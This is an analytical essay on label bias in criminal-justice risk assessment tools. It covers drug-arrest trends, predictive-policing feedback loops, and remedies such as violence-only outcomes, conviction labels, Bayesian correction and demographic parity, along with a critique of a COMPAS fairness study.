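*Crime and the Criminologists*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Sampson's book on the Chicago data, objects that part of the argument is a tautology, because a fall in arrest rates across society automatically lowers each person's risk of arrest. This is a fair objection to using arrests as evidence about people's character. But it doesn't make an old risk assessment tool accurate, because the tool's scores stay the same while the arrest rate falls.

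### Marijuana reform and the fall in drug arrests

American drug enforcement has changed most for marijuana, which 24 states have legalised for adults. The table combines total drug arrests from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2021), figures from Drug War Facts' *Total Annual Arrests in the US by Type of Offense*, and FBI data reported in NORML's *Nearly 1 in 4 US Drug Arrests Are for Marijuana Possession* (2026). NORML campaigns for marijuana law reform.

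| Year | Marijuana arrests | Other drug arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 734,000 | 845,000 |
| 2007 | 873,000 | 968,000 |
| 2020 | 350,000 | 805,000 |
| 2025 | 218,000 | 641,000 |

Between 2007 and 2025, recorded marijuana arrests fell by 75% and other recorded drug arrests by 34%. The actual declines were probably somewhat smaller, because the FBI changed how it collects data in 2021, about 13% of police agencies did not report for 2025, and some marijuana arrests are recorded only as unspecified drug offences.

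Missing reports are unlikely to explain most of the decline in drug arrests. The FBI's *Estimated Number of Arrests* gives about 1.56 million for 2019, compared with 859,000 reported for 2025. Agencies that reported arrests throughout 2024 and 2025 account for about 90% of the FBI's national estimate for violent crime. If the drug figures are incomplete to the same degree, the 2025 total would be about 950,000, still 39% below 2019.

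Legalisation and lighter enforcement affect a tool's predictions differently. Where marijuana is legal, an adult who uses it within the rules commits no offence, so a tool built before the change can overstate both reoffence and rearrest. Where it is still illegal but police make fewer arrests, the tool overstates only rearrest. In either case, old arrests can continue to raise scores. Someone arrested twice for possession in 2007 may still score higher than a younger person with the same habit who was never arrested.

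Police in most counties have enforced marijuana laws more heavily against Black users, so cutting enforcement by the same proportion for both groups would prevent more arrests per Black user than per White user. A tool built before the cut would then tend to overestimate the chance of rearrest more for Black people, provided that the marijuana arrest would have been their only one.

The decline also varies by place and offence. Police in Vermont made 16 arrests for marijuana possession in 2025, while police in Texas made over 29,000 marijuana arrests. Marijuana made up 62% of drug arrests in Louisiana, according to NORML's *In Six States Over Half of All Drug Arrests Are for Marijuana* (2026). Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug Arrests Stayed High Even as Imprisonment Fell From 2009 to 2019* (2022) shows that arrests for selling drugs fell by about a third over that decade, while possession arrests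 barely changed. A tool from 2009 could therefore have become outdated for sellers but not for users.

Enforcement can also increase. Total drug arrests rose by 3% in 2025. Reported violent crime fell by an estimated 9.3% that year, but arrests for it fell by only 2% among agencies that reported in both years. These figures imply about 8% more arrests per reported violent crime, so an older tool would tend to underestimate rearrest among violent reoffenders.

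### When predictions direct the patrols

Predictions can also change enforcement. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find become data for the next forecast.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this loop using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining the national drug survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

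Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a major vendor, on police drug records for each day of 2011. If police had followed its forecasts, they would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people. At this stage the algorithm was only reproducing the existing pattern of enforcement. To simulate feedback, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The forecasts then concentrated increasingly on the places the algorithm had already targeted.

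PredPol says that its software uses no data on race, but the location of past arrests can produce the same disparity. The Markup (2021) points out a more important limitation, that the Oakland study used none of the company's actual predictions. Another difficulty is that people may buy or carry drugs far from home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that the feedback result does not require accurate estimates of where drug crime occurs. The result does require police to find more crime where the software sends them, and the 20% figure for that increase was an assumption.

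Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a mathematical model based on an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

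If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on early luck, and the police never learn that the rates are equal. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, even though the officer detects crime equally well in both.

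Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the data regardless of where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and residents of both neighbourhoods are equally likely to report crime, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends 53.6% of patrols to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate, close to its 52.4% share of crime. Runaway feedback is therefore a much greater danger for drug offences than for crimes that victims report.

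A later simulation with crime data from Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), compared three systems. Racial disparities grew in most scenarios, but not steadily. When the pattern of crime changed during the simulation, police attention sometimes moved from neighbourhoods of one race to those of another.

### From places to people

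Ensign and colleagues wrote only that they "believe" recidivism tools may have similar problems, because courts see outcomes only for the people they release. Supervision may also cause such problems. Where scores help decide how closely officers supervise people, as with the federal PCRA, extra visits or drug tests may detect more offences.

Suppose 40% of people with high ratings and 20% of those with low ratings reoffend, and police catch half of the reoffenders in each group. The rearrest rates are then 20% and 10%. If closer supervision leads police to catch 75% of the reoffenders with high ratings, that group's rearrest rate rises to 30%. A tool retrained on these records would rate people in that group as three times as risky as the others, although they are only twice as likely to reoffend.

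This loop has a limit that the patrol model lacks. Even if supervision caught every reoffender with a high rating, the rearrest rate among people rated high could not exceed 40%, or four times the rate among those rated low. But an individual's score could still keep rising. If two people offend equally often and one happens to be arrested first, that person may get a higher score, closer supervision and then more arrests, much as one of two identical neighbourhoods can end up with most of the patrols.

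Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. A detained defendant has little opportunity to be rearrested, and a programme for people with high scores may reduce their offending. Either would lower the rearrest rate among people the tool rated high risk. The patrol simulations cannot show which effect is larger, because they do not include supervision, detention or treatment.

Police sometimes act directly on predictions about individuals. Lum and Isaac describe a Chicago "heat list", based partly on arrest data, of about 400 people whom the police department expected to be involved in violence. In late 2013 a police commander visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, and warned him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with police.

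A high score may also change the behaviour of the person scored. In the Vital City essay, Sampson describes a "character trap" in which a criminal label causes people to lose jobs and social ties, making further crime more likely. Reoffending itself would then increase, whereas closer supervision could raise the rearrest rate without any new offending. Either effect would make the original score look more accurate in a test based on arrests.

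For software that directs patrols, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that officers discover, and discarding more of them in places where the software is more likely to send police. In their simulations, this brought the distribution of patrols close to the true distribution of crime. The correction works because the software's forecasts give the chance of a patrol in each place. A similar correction for individuals would need to account for how much supervision raised each person's chance of detection, which arrest records do not show.

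## Which remedies work, and on what assumptions?

A remedy can change what a tool predicts or which information it uses, correct its scores, or require it to treat groups alike. Each remedy replaces the assumption that reoffenders in every group are equally likely to be arrested with another assumption about offences that never reach a police record. It reduces label bias only if the new assumption is closer to the truth.

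### The outcomes that tools predict now

Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), found that most American tools estimated the chance of arrest for any offence, and only a few estimated the chance of arrest for a particular type of crime. Pretrial tools usually also predict missed court dates, as the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019) describes.

| Tool | Outcome |
|---|---|
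| PATTERN (US federal prisons) | Any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years |
| Public Safety Assessment (US pretrial courts) | Missing court; new criminal activity; new violent criminal activity |
| COMPAS recidivism scale (US) | New misdemeanour or felony offence within two years |
| OGRS3 (England and Wales) | Reconviction |

The PATTERN entry follows the National Institute of Justice's 2024 review. The COMPAS entry comes from the company's 2015 guide, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote. Terms such as "offence" and "criminal activity" can mislead, because developers can count only what officials record, such as arrests and charges.

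### Predicting only violent arrests

If a tool predicts only arrests for violence, a drug arrest no longer counts as reoffending. The tool's scores are comparable between groups if violent offenders in each group are equally likely to be arrested. Police and survey data neither confirm nor rule out this assumption.

Arrests for violence are also much rarer than arrests overall. Among the people under federal supervision whom Skeem and Lowenkamp studied, 24% of the White group had a new arrest of any kind, but only 6% had one for violence. At those rates, a county with 2,000 such people would have 480 with any new arrest to learn from, but only 120 with an arrest for violence. The margin of error, relative to the rate, would be more than twice as large for violence as for any arrest.

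The rarity of arrests for violence also lowers a tool's predictive value. Suppose police arrest 80 of 1,000 people for violence, and a tool had flagged 200 of the 1,000, including 40 of the 80. A court that detained everyone flagged would hold four people who would not have been arrested for violence for every one who would have been, although some of the four might have committed violence without being caught.

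The label also needs checking. Mayson notes that some instruments said to predict violence count any allegation of it, even if no arrest follows. A tool that predicts violence can still use a person's drug record, as the Public Safety Assessment does by counting past convictions and pending charges.

A less drastic option is to drop only drug arrests from the outcome. In the earlier example of two groups that differed only in their chance of a drug arrest, the overall chances of arrest were 59% and 55%. Without drug arrests, both are 50%. People who commit only drug offences then count as not rearrested, which suits a court that is not trying to prevent drug use. But the other offences still need to be evenly enforced, and the county figures for drunkenness and drunk driving suggest that some are not.

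### Convictions instead of arrests

Researchers outside the United States more often predict convictions. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 machine-learning studies of recidivism. Two predicted rearrest and seven predicted reconviction, and six of those seven were outside the United States.

Courts can convict only people the authorities have identified, so much of the inequality in arrests carries over to convictions. Suppose police arrest 50% of reoffenders in one group and 25% in another, and 60% of those arrested in each group are convicted. A reoffender's chance of conviction is then 30% in the first group and 15% in the second. The ratio is still two to one, so a calibration test based on convictions is wrong by the same factor as one based on arrests.

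Using convictions instead of arrests reduces the ratio between the two groups' chances of being recorded for the same offence only if a smaller share of arrests leads to conviction in the group that police arrest more. Suppose the chances of arrest are 50% in that group and 25% in the other. If 50% of arrests in the first group and 70% in the second lead to conviction, the chances of conviction are 25% and 17.5%. If prosecutors and courts treat the first group more harshly, the ratio grows. Using convictions is a clear improvement mainly where many arrests are mistaken.

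They also do not prevent feedback. Verrey and colleagues built their forecasts on the Police National Computer, a British database of convictions. They propose sending each forecast to the local police, who could increase their supervision of people predicted to reoffend. Extra supervision could lead to convictions for offences that police would otherwise have missed, and those convictions would enter the same database.

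### Separate tools and fewer inputs

Developers can build a separate tool for each type of offence, so that the risk of rape, which has a low chance of arrest, is not hidden among the more numerous assaults. Courts could then decide how much weight to give each risk. This approach still assumes that everyone who commits a given type of offence has the same chance of arrest, and rare offences provide little data.

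Separate tools for each jurisdiction deal with differences such as the one between Memphis and Nashville, but only if courts also set separate thresholds. A state that detained everyone above the same score would still be stricter in Nashville, where a given risk of rearrest means a lower risk of reoffence than in Memphis. A citywide tool also does not correct for uneven policing between neighbourhoods.

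Leaving out location or arrests for minor offences requires assuming instead that the omitted information reflects enforcement more than behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gave the exact condition under which leaving out location works.

Omitting inputs that reveal group membership prevents a tool from learning how arrest rates differ between groups. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B are rearrested, the groups are the same size, and none of the tool's inputs reveals group membership. The tool would give both groups an average score of 15%. That is an improvement if the groups reoffend equally often, but if group A reoffends twice as often, the scores would miss a real difference.

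When a developer leaves out an input, the others usually carry some of the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments that varied how well a model's inputs predicted group membership. Label bias combined with inputs that predicted membership well was far more harmful than having too few members of a group in the data. Removing one input may therefore achieve little if a combination of the others conveys the same information.

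### Dividing scores by the chance of arrest

If developers knew each group's arrest probability, they could divide the rearrest scores by it to get the chance of reoffending, as long as the probability did not vary with the score. The result is very sensitive to the estimate of that probability. Fogliato and colleagues used two methods to estimate it for White defendants in Broward County, and got about 85% with one and 45% with the other. A White defendant with a 30% chance of rearrest would have a 35% chance of reoffending on the first estimate and a 67% chance on the second.

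Police incident data cannot supply the missing number alone, for several reasons:

- They leave out crimes that nobody reports. For violence, victims and witnesses seem to report a larger share of crimes by Black offenders than by White ones.
- They contain a drug offence only if police have already found it. Once police had recorded a marijuana incident, they were about equally likely to arrest young Black and young White men, so dividing by those arrest rates would correct almost nothing.
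- They give a rate per incident. Converting it into a chance of arrest per person requires the number of offences each person commits.
- They often lack the offender's race when police have no suspect or description.

Victim surveys can help estimate unreported violence, and surveys of people's own behaviour can help estimate drug use and how often people offend. Zilka and colleagues combined such sources to add synthetic offences to real arrest records. A developer could train a tool on records like these, but its scores would depend on national arrest rates and on the rule for distributing hidden offences, as the results for Harris County did.

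### Modelling the error

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, treat offending as a hidden quantity and estimate it together with the process that turns it into arrests. Their criminal justice example is a simulation based on Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' causal diagram. In it, the average level of arrests in a neighbourhood is:

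average arrests = (α + γβ) × level of policing

Here α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and β is the relationship between the neighbourhood's level of policing and its residents' behaviour. We can estimate only the total in brackets, α + βγ, from the data. If γ is 0.4 and the total is 0.38, people in heavily policed areas could offend more than people elsewhere (β = 0.2, α = 0.30) or no more than them (β = 0, α = 0.38).

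A Bayesian model distinguishes between such possibilities using *priors*, probability distributions that express what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Mikhaeil and colleagues centred their priors for β and γ on the true values, which they knew because they had created the data. With these priors, the model predicted offending better than regressions trained on arrests, with or without the neighbourhood as an input. It did nearly as well as a model trained on offending itself, and its errors were unrelated to the level of policing.

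The researchers then gave the model wrong values for β and γ. An error in either made the predictions less accurate, and avoiding systematic errors between neighbourhoods required a correct β. No real data set contains that value, and Mikhaeil and colleagues call the true crime rate "empirically inaccessible".

In their second example, Mikhaeil and colleagues corrected a model trained on diabetes diagnoses. An estimated 29% of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those who have it. These estimates come from a national health survey that measures people's blood sugar. After the correction, the model's predictions closely matched the disease rates in both groups. The method required a way to detect diabetes in people without a diagnosis, and criminologists have no comparable test for offending.

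For risk assessment tools, the method is therefore more useful for showing assumptions than for replacing scores. An analyst can use wide priors, so that the predictions reflect uncertainty about policing, or vary β and γ in a sensitivity analysis.

### Legal limits on adjusting by race

Even a good estimate might be unusable in the United States. Dividing scores by a different number for each race would give Black and White defendants with identical records different scores. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using such information may violate the Equal Protection Clause, and they offer no general solution.

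Using race to decide which other inputs belong in an algorithm may be easier to defend than some other uses of race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that this use is not necessarily unlawful. For example, developers who found that drug arrests predicted violence poorly for Black defendants might give drug arrests less weight for everyone. A defendant's own race would not directly change their score.

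Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and argue that fairness constraints should not count as unlawful affirmative action, even after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions. They reason that the constraints remove bias that the algorithm itself has added. Courts have not settled the question. Their argument also relies on evidence that the algorithm adds bias, and that evidence has another explanation.

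In areas such as employment, housing and lending, American law also prohibits some practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that these rules do not apply to every decision, but they think the same principle should guide policy on risk assessment tools.

Corrections by offence or police district avoid classifying people by race. They can remove the part of a racial gap that comes from differences in offence or place, but not the part that comes from police treating Black and White people differently when they commit the same offence in the same place.

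### Do equal shares of high ratings repair label bias?

Demographic parity requires equal shares of high ratings in each group. Whether it makes predictions better depends on why the shares differed.

Suppose a probation service can closely supervise 600 people from two groups of 1,000 each. Some people have a 60% chance of reoffending and the rest have a 40% chance. The service chooses those with the highest predicted chance of rearrest.

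In the first case, each group contains 300 people with the higher risk, but police catch half of reoffenders in group A and a quarter in group B. The chance of rearrest is then 30% for higher-risk people and 20% for lower-risk people in group A, compared with 15% and 10% in group B, so the service chooses nobody from group B. In the second case, police catch half of reoffenders in both groups, but 500 people in group A and 100 in group B have the higher risk.

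| | Chosen by rearrest score (A / B) | Expected reoffenders among them | Chosen with equal shares (A / B) | Expected reoffenders among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk, unequal arrest | 600 / 0 | 300 | 300 / 300 | 360 |
| Unequal risk, same arrest | 500 / 100 | 360 | 300 / 300 | 320 |

When only the chance of arrest differs, equal shares are both fairer and more accurate. When only the risk differs, they overcorrect: the service passes over 200 people in group A with a 60% risk and supervises 200 in group B with a 40% risk. Mayson points out that most crime is between people of the same race, so if a tool makes this kind of error and misses more offences by Black people, most of the additional victims will be Black.

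A gap in scores may reflect both unequal chances of arrest and a real difference in reoffending. As with leaving out the neighbourhood, removing the gap then helps only if the real difference is less than half as large. A tool calibrated to ProPublica's figures would predict rearrest for 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants. Removing that 12-point gap would bring the scores closer to the true difference in reoffending if Black defendants' reoffending rate was less than six points higher than White defendants', and take them further from it if the difference was larger.

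### Can a constraint cost nothing in accuracy?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai claim that fairness constraints need not make a tool less accurate about reoffending. They are replying to critics who measure accuracy by rearrest. When a constraint makes a tool worse at predicting rearrest, these critics infer that courts will release more people who commit crimes. The first case in the table shows that this inference can be wrong. Whether it is wrong about COMPAS depends on how much the groups differ in offending and in their chances of arrest.

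#### The premise about offending

The article states that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and adds in a footnote that the only reliable figures are about who is arrested. But victim surveys provide evidence about offenders whom police never arrested. In Beck's figures for 2018, victims described 29% of offenders in non-fatal violent crimes as Black, and 36% in the serious ones, compared with about 13% of the population.

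These figures contradict the premise for violent crime but not for drug offences, which White respondents reported committing more often in Mitchell and Caudy's survey. They also do not show that race causes violence. Mayson attributes differences in crime rates to segregation, poverty and unequal opportunity.

Victim surveys also cover the whole population, whereas a fairness test of a risk assessment tool should compare people who are already defendants, prisoners or on probation. Black and White people in those groups could reoffend equally often even if crime rates differ by race outside them. Victim surveys cannot show whether they do, because victims rarely know whether an offender has been assessed before.

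Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis by Kochel and colleagues (2011) as evidence of bias in arrests. It found that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than White ones. The meta-analysis covers only people whom officers had already encountered, so it leaves out offenders whom police never identify. Such offenders accounted for a large part of the difference between cities in arrests for assault.

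#### What the Broward County file contains

ProPublica's file records the scores that COMPAS gave defendants when Broward County used it, not the data Northpointe used to build it, and the company keeps the model secret. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai analyse those scores, but they describe the file as the COMPAS training data and conclude that it shows bias in what the model learned.

The 60,789 rows also overstate the number of people, because each of the roughly 20,000 assessments has three rows, one each for recidivism, violence and missed court dates. A third of the scores therefore concern missed court dates, which have little to do with bias in arrests.

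According to the article, Black defendants' scores were an estimated 12% to 19% higher with criminal history held constant. But its list of variables includes age, sex, marital status and custody status, and no prior arrests or convictions. Part of the gap may therefore reflect longer criminal records among Black defendants. Unequal policing may have lengthened those records, but the comparison cannot show by how much because it leaves them out.

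The article's second main finding is that ordinary AI models amplify bias. High ratings were 2.07 times as common among Black people as among others in COMPAS's own scores, and 2.66 times as common in the predictions of a logistic regression trained to reproduce those ratings. The increase could arise without biased arrests. Suppose 60% of unmarried defendants and 40% of married ones have high ratings, and a model's only input is marital status. The model is most accurate if it rates every unmarried defendant high and every married one low, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. Any model that assigns each person the more likely category can exaggerate differences in this way.

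#### What the constrained model did

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested fairness constraints by comparing an ordinary model with one adjusted for demographic parity, using data on who was rearrested within two years. The counts below treat "positive" as low risk, as the article's conclusion does, although an earlier passage in the article defines it as high risk.

| | Black, ordinary model | Black, equal shares | Others, ordinary model | Others, equal shares |
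|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Rated high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Rated high risk and rearrested | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |

The adjusted model equalises the shares by rating almost nobody high risk. It rates 98% of Black people and 99% of others low risk, including about 95% of those who were rearrested. Most of the apparent gain for people without a new arrest comes from rating nearly everyone low risk.

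The counts also limit how much hidden offending could help the adjusted model. If everyone who was rearrested had committed an offence, the ordinary model classified at least 92 more Black people correctly than a tool that rates everybody low risk, because 155 of its high ratings were correct and at most 63 were wrong. The adjusted model gave only 14 Black people high ratings, so it can beat that tool by at most 14 people. The ordinary model was therefore right about at least 78 more Black people than the adjusted model, however many reoffenders police missed. Among others, the margin is at least 19.

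This constraint made the model less accurate about reoffending, unless about a quarter of those 155 people had been arrested without having committed any offence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could reply that courts care about violent crime, and that many of the rearrests may have been for minor offences. We cannot tell from the table whether the adjusted model was better at predicting violence. The table is also not evidence against demographic parity in general, since another model could give high ratings to a larger but still equal share of each group.

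Their other constraint, on error rates, fits their argument better. It reduced accuracy in predicting rearrest by at most one percentage point in either group. But the adjusted model missed 51% of the Black people who were rearrested and 72% of the others, so its error rates for rearrest were unequal.

### When biased policing makes a tool more lenient

Biased data do not always bias a tool in the expected direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) models police who search pedestrians for contraband. In the model, officers notice suspicious behaviour that they do not record, and are more willing to search Black people than White people.

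Suppose half of Black pedestrians behave suspiciously, and 40% of that half carry contraband, compared with 10% of the other half. Unbiased officers search only the suspicious half, while biased officers search both halves.

| What the tool learns from | Predicted risk, unbiased searches | Predicted risk, biased searches |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who were searched | 40% | 25% |
| Everyone, counting the unsearched as carrying nothing | 20% | 25% |

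A tool trained only on searched people rates Black pedestrians as less risky when officers are more biased against them, because the extra searches are of people who rarely carry contraband. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. If developers instead count everyone who was not searched as innocent, the tool rates Black pedestrians as riskier when officers are more biased.

They found both effects in records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They took stops that led to a search and deleted some of the search results to simulate different levels of bias. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on only the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, but more were placed there when the deleted searches were counted as finding nothing.

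Rearrest data resemble the case in which a tool inherits bias, since developers count everyone without a new arrest as a non-reoffender. But bias may also be reversed in pretrial tools, which learn only from defendants whom judges released. If judges release Black defendants only when they seem especially safe, those in the data will be less risky than other Black defendants with the same record. A tool trained on them would tend to underestimate the risk of Black defendants in general, although uneven arrests could raise its estimates.

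Rambachan and Roth assume that a search accurately reveals whether someone has contraband, so their result does not cover fabricated or ignored evidence. The result still means that a developer needs to know how biased decisions entered the data before choosing a correction. A constraint that lowers Black defendants' scores could make the error worse if the tool already underestimated their risk.

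### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson argues that the problem lies in prediction itself, which most technical remedies don't address. All prediction relies on the future resembling the past, so if police arrested Black people more often in the past, any accurate prediction of arrest will rate them as riskier. In Mayson's view, removing inputs or equalising ratings distorts the prediction but doesn't change the pattern of arrests behind it.

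The right response depends on where the inequality comes from. If police enforce the law unevenly, Mayson would have the tool predict an outcome that reflects crime more fairly. If no such outcome exists, officials should not use the prediction to restrict anyone's liberty. If groups really do differ in serious offending, adjusting the data cannot remove the disparity without making the predictions worse, and courts should address it through how they respond to the predictions.

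Arrest records alone rarely show which situation applies. Mayson's rule is therefore hard to satisfy, because officials would need positive evidence that an outcome measures crime fairly before using it to detain people. Arrest for any offence fails that standard where many of the arrests are for drugs. Arrest for violence might meet it in some places, but the evidence on reporting and arrest rates is too mixed to assume that it does everywhere.

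Abandoning the tools would not remove the problem either. A judge without a score still reads the defendant's arrest record and has to guess whether the defendant will reoffend. Mayson expects such judgements to be as unequal as a tool's and harder to examine, which is plausible, though Mayson does not measure it. However, a judge can ask what led to an arrest and give it less weight, which a fixed points scale does not allow.

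Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think that minorities would fare better without COMPAS, but they compared its scores with another model's, not with judges' decisions. They also cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac that gives reason to doubt judges' neutrality. It found that judges in Virginia gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score. If the scores overstated Black defendants' risk, the gap in sentences between equally risky Black and White defendants would be even larger.

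Mayson proposes responding to high risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. An inaccurate score then does less damage, because a person wrongly rated high risk receives help they may not need instead of losing their freedom. This holds only if the support is separate from surveillance, since drug tests and frequent reporting could lead to new arrests among the people the programme was meant to help.
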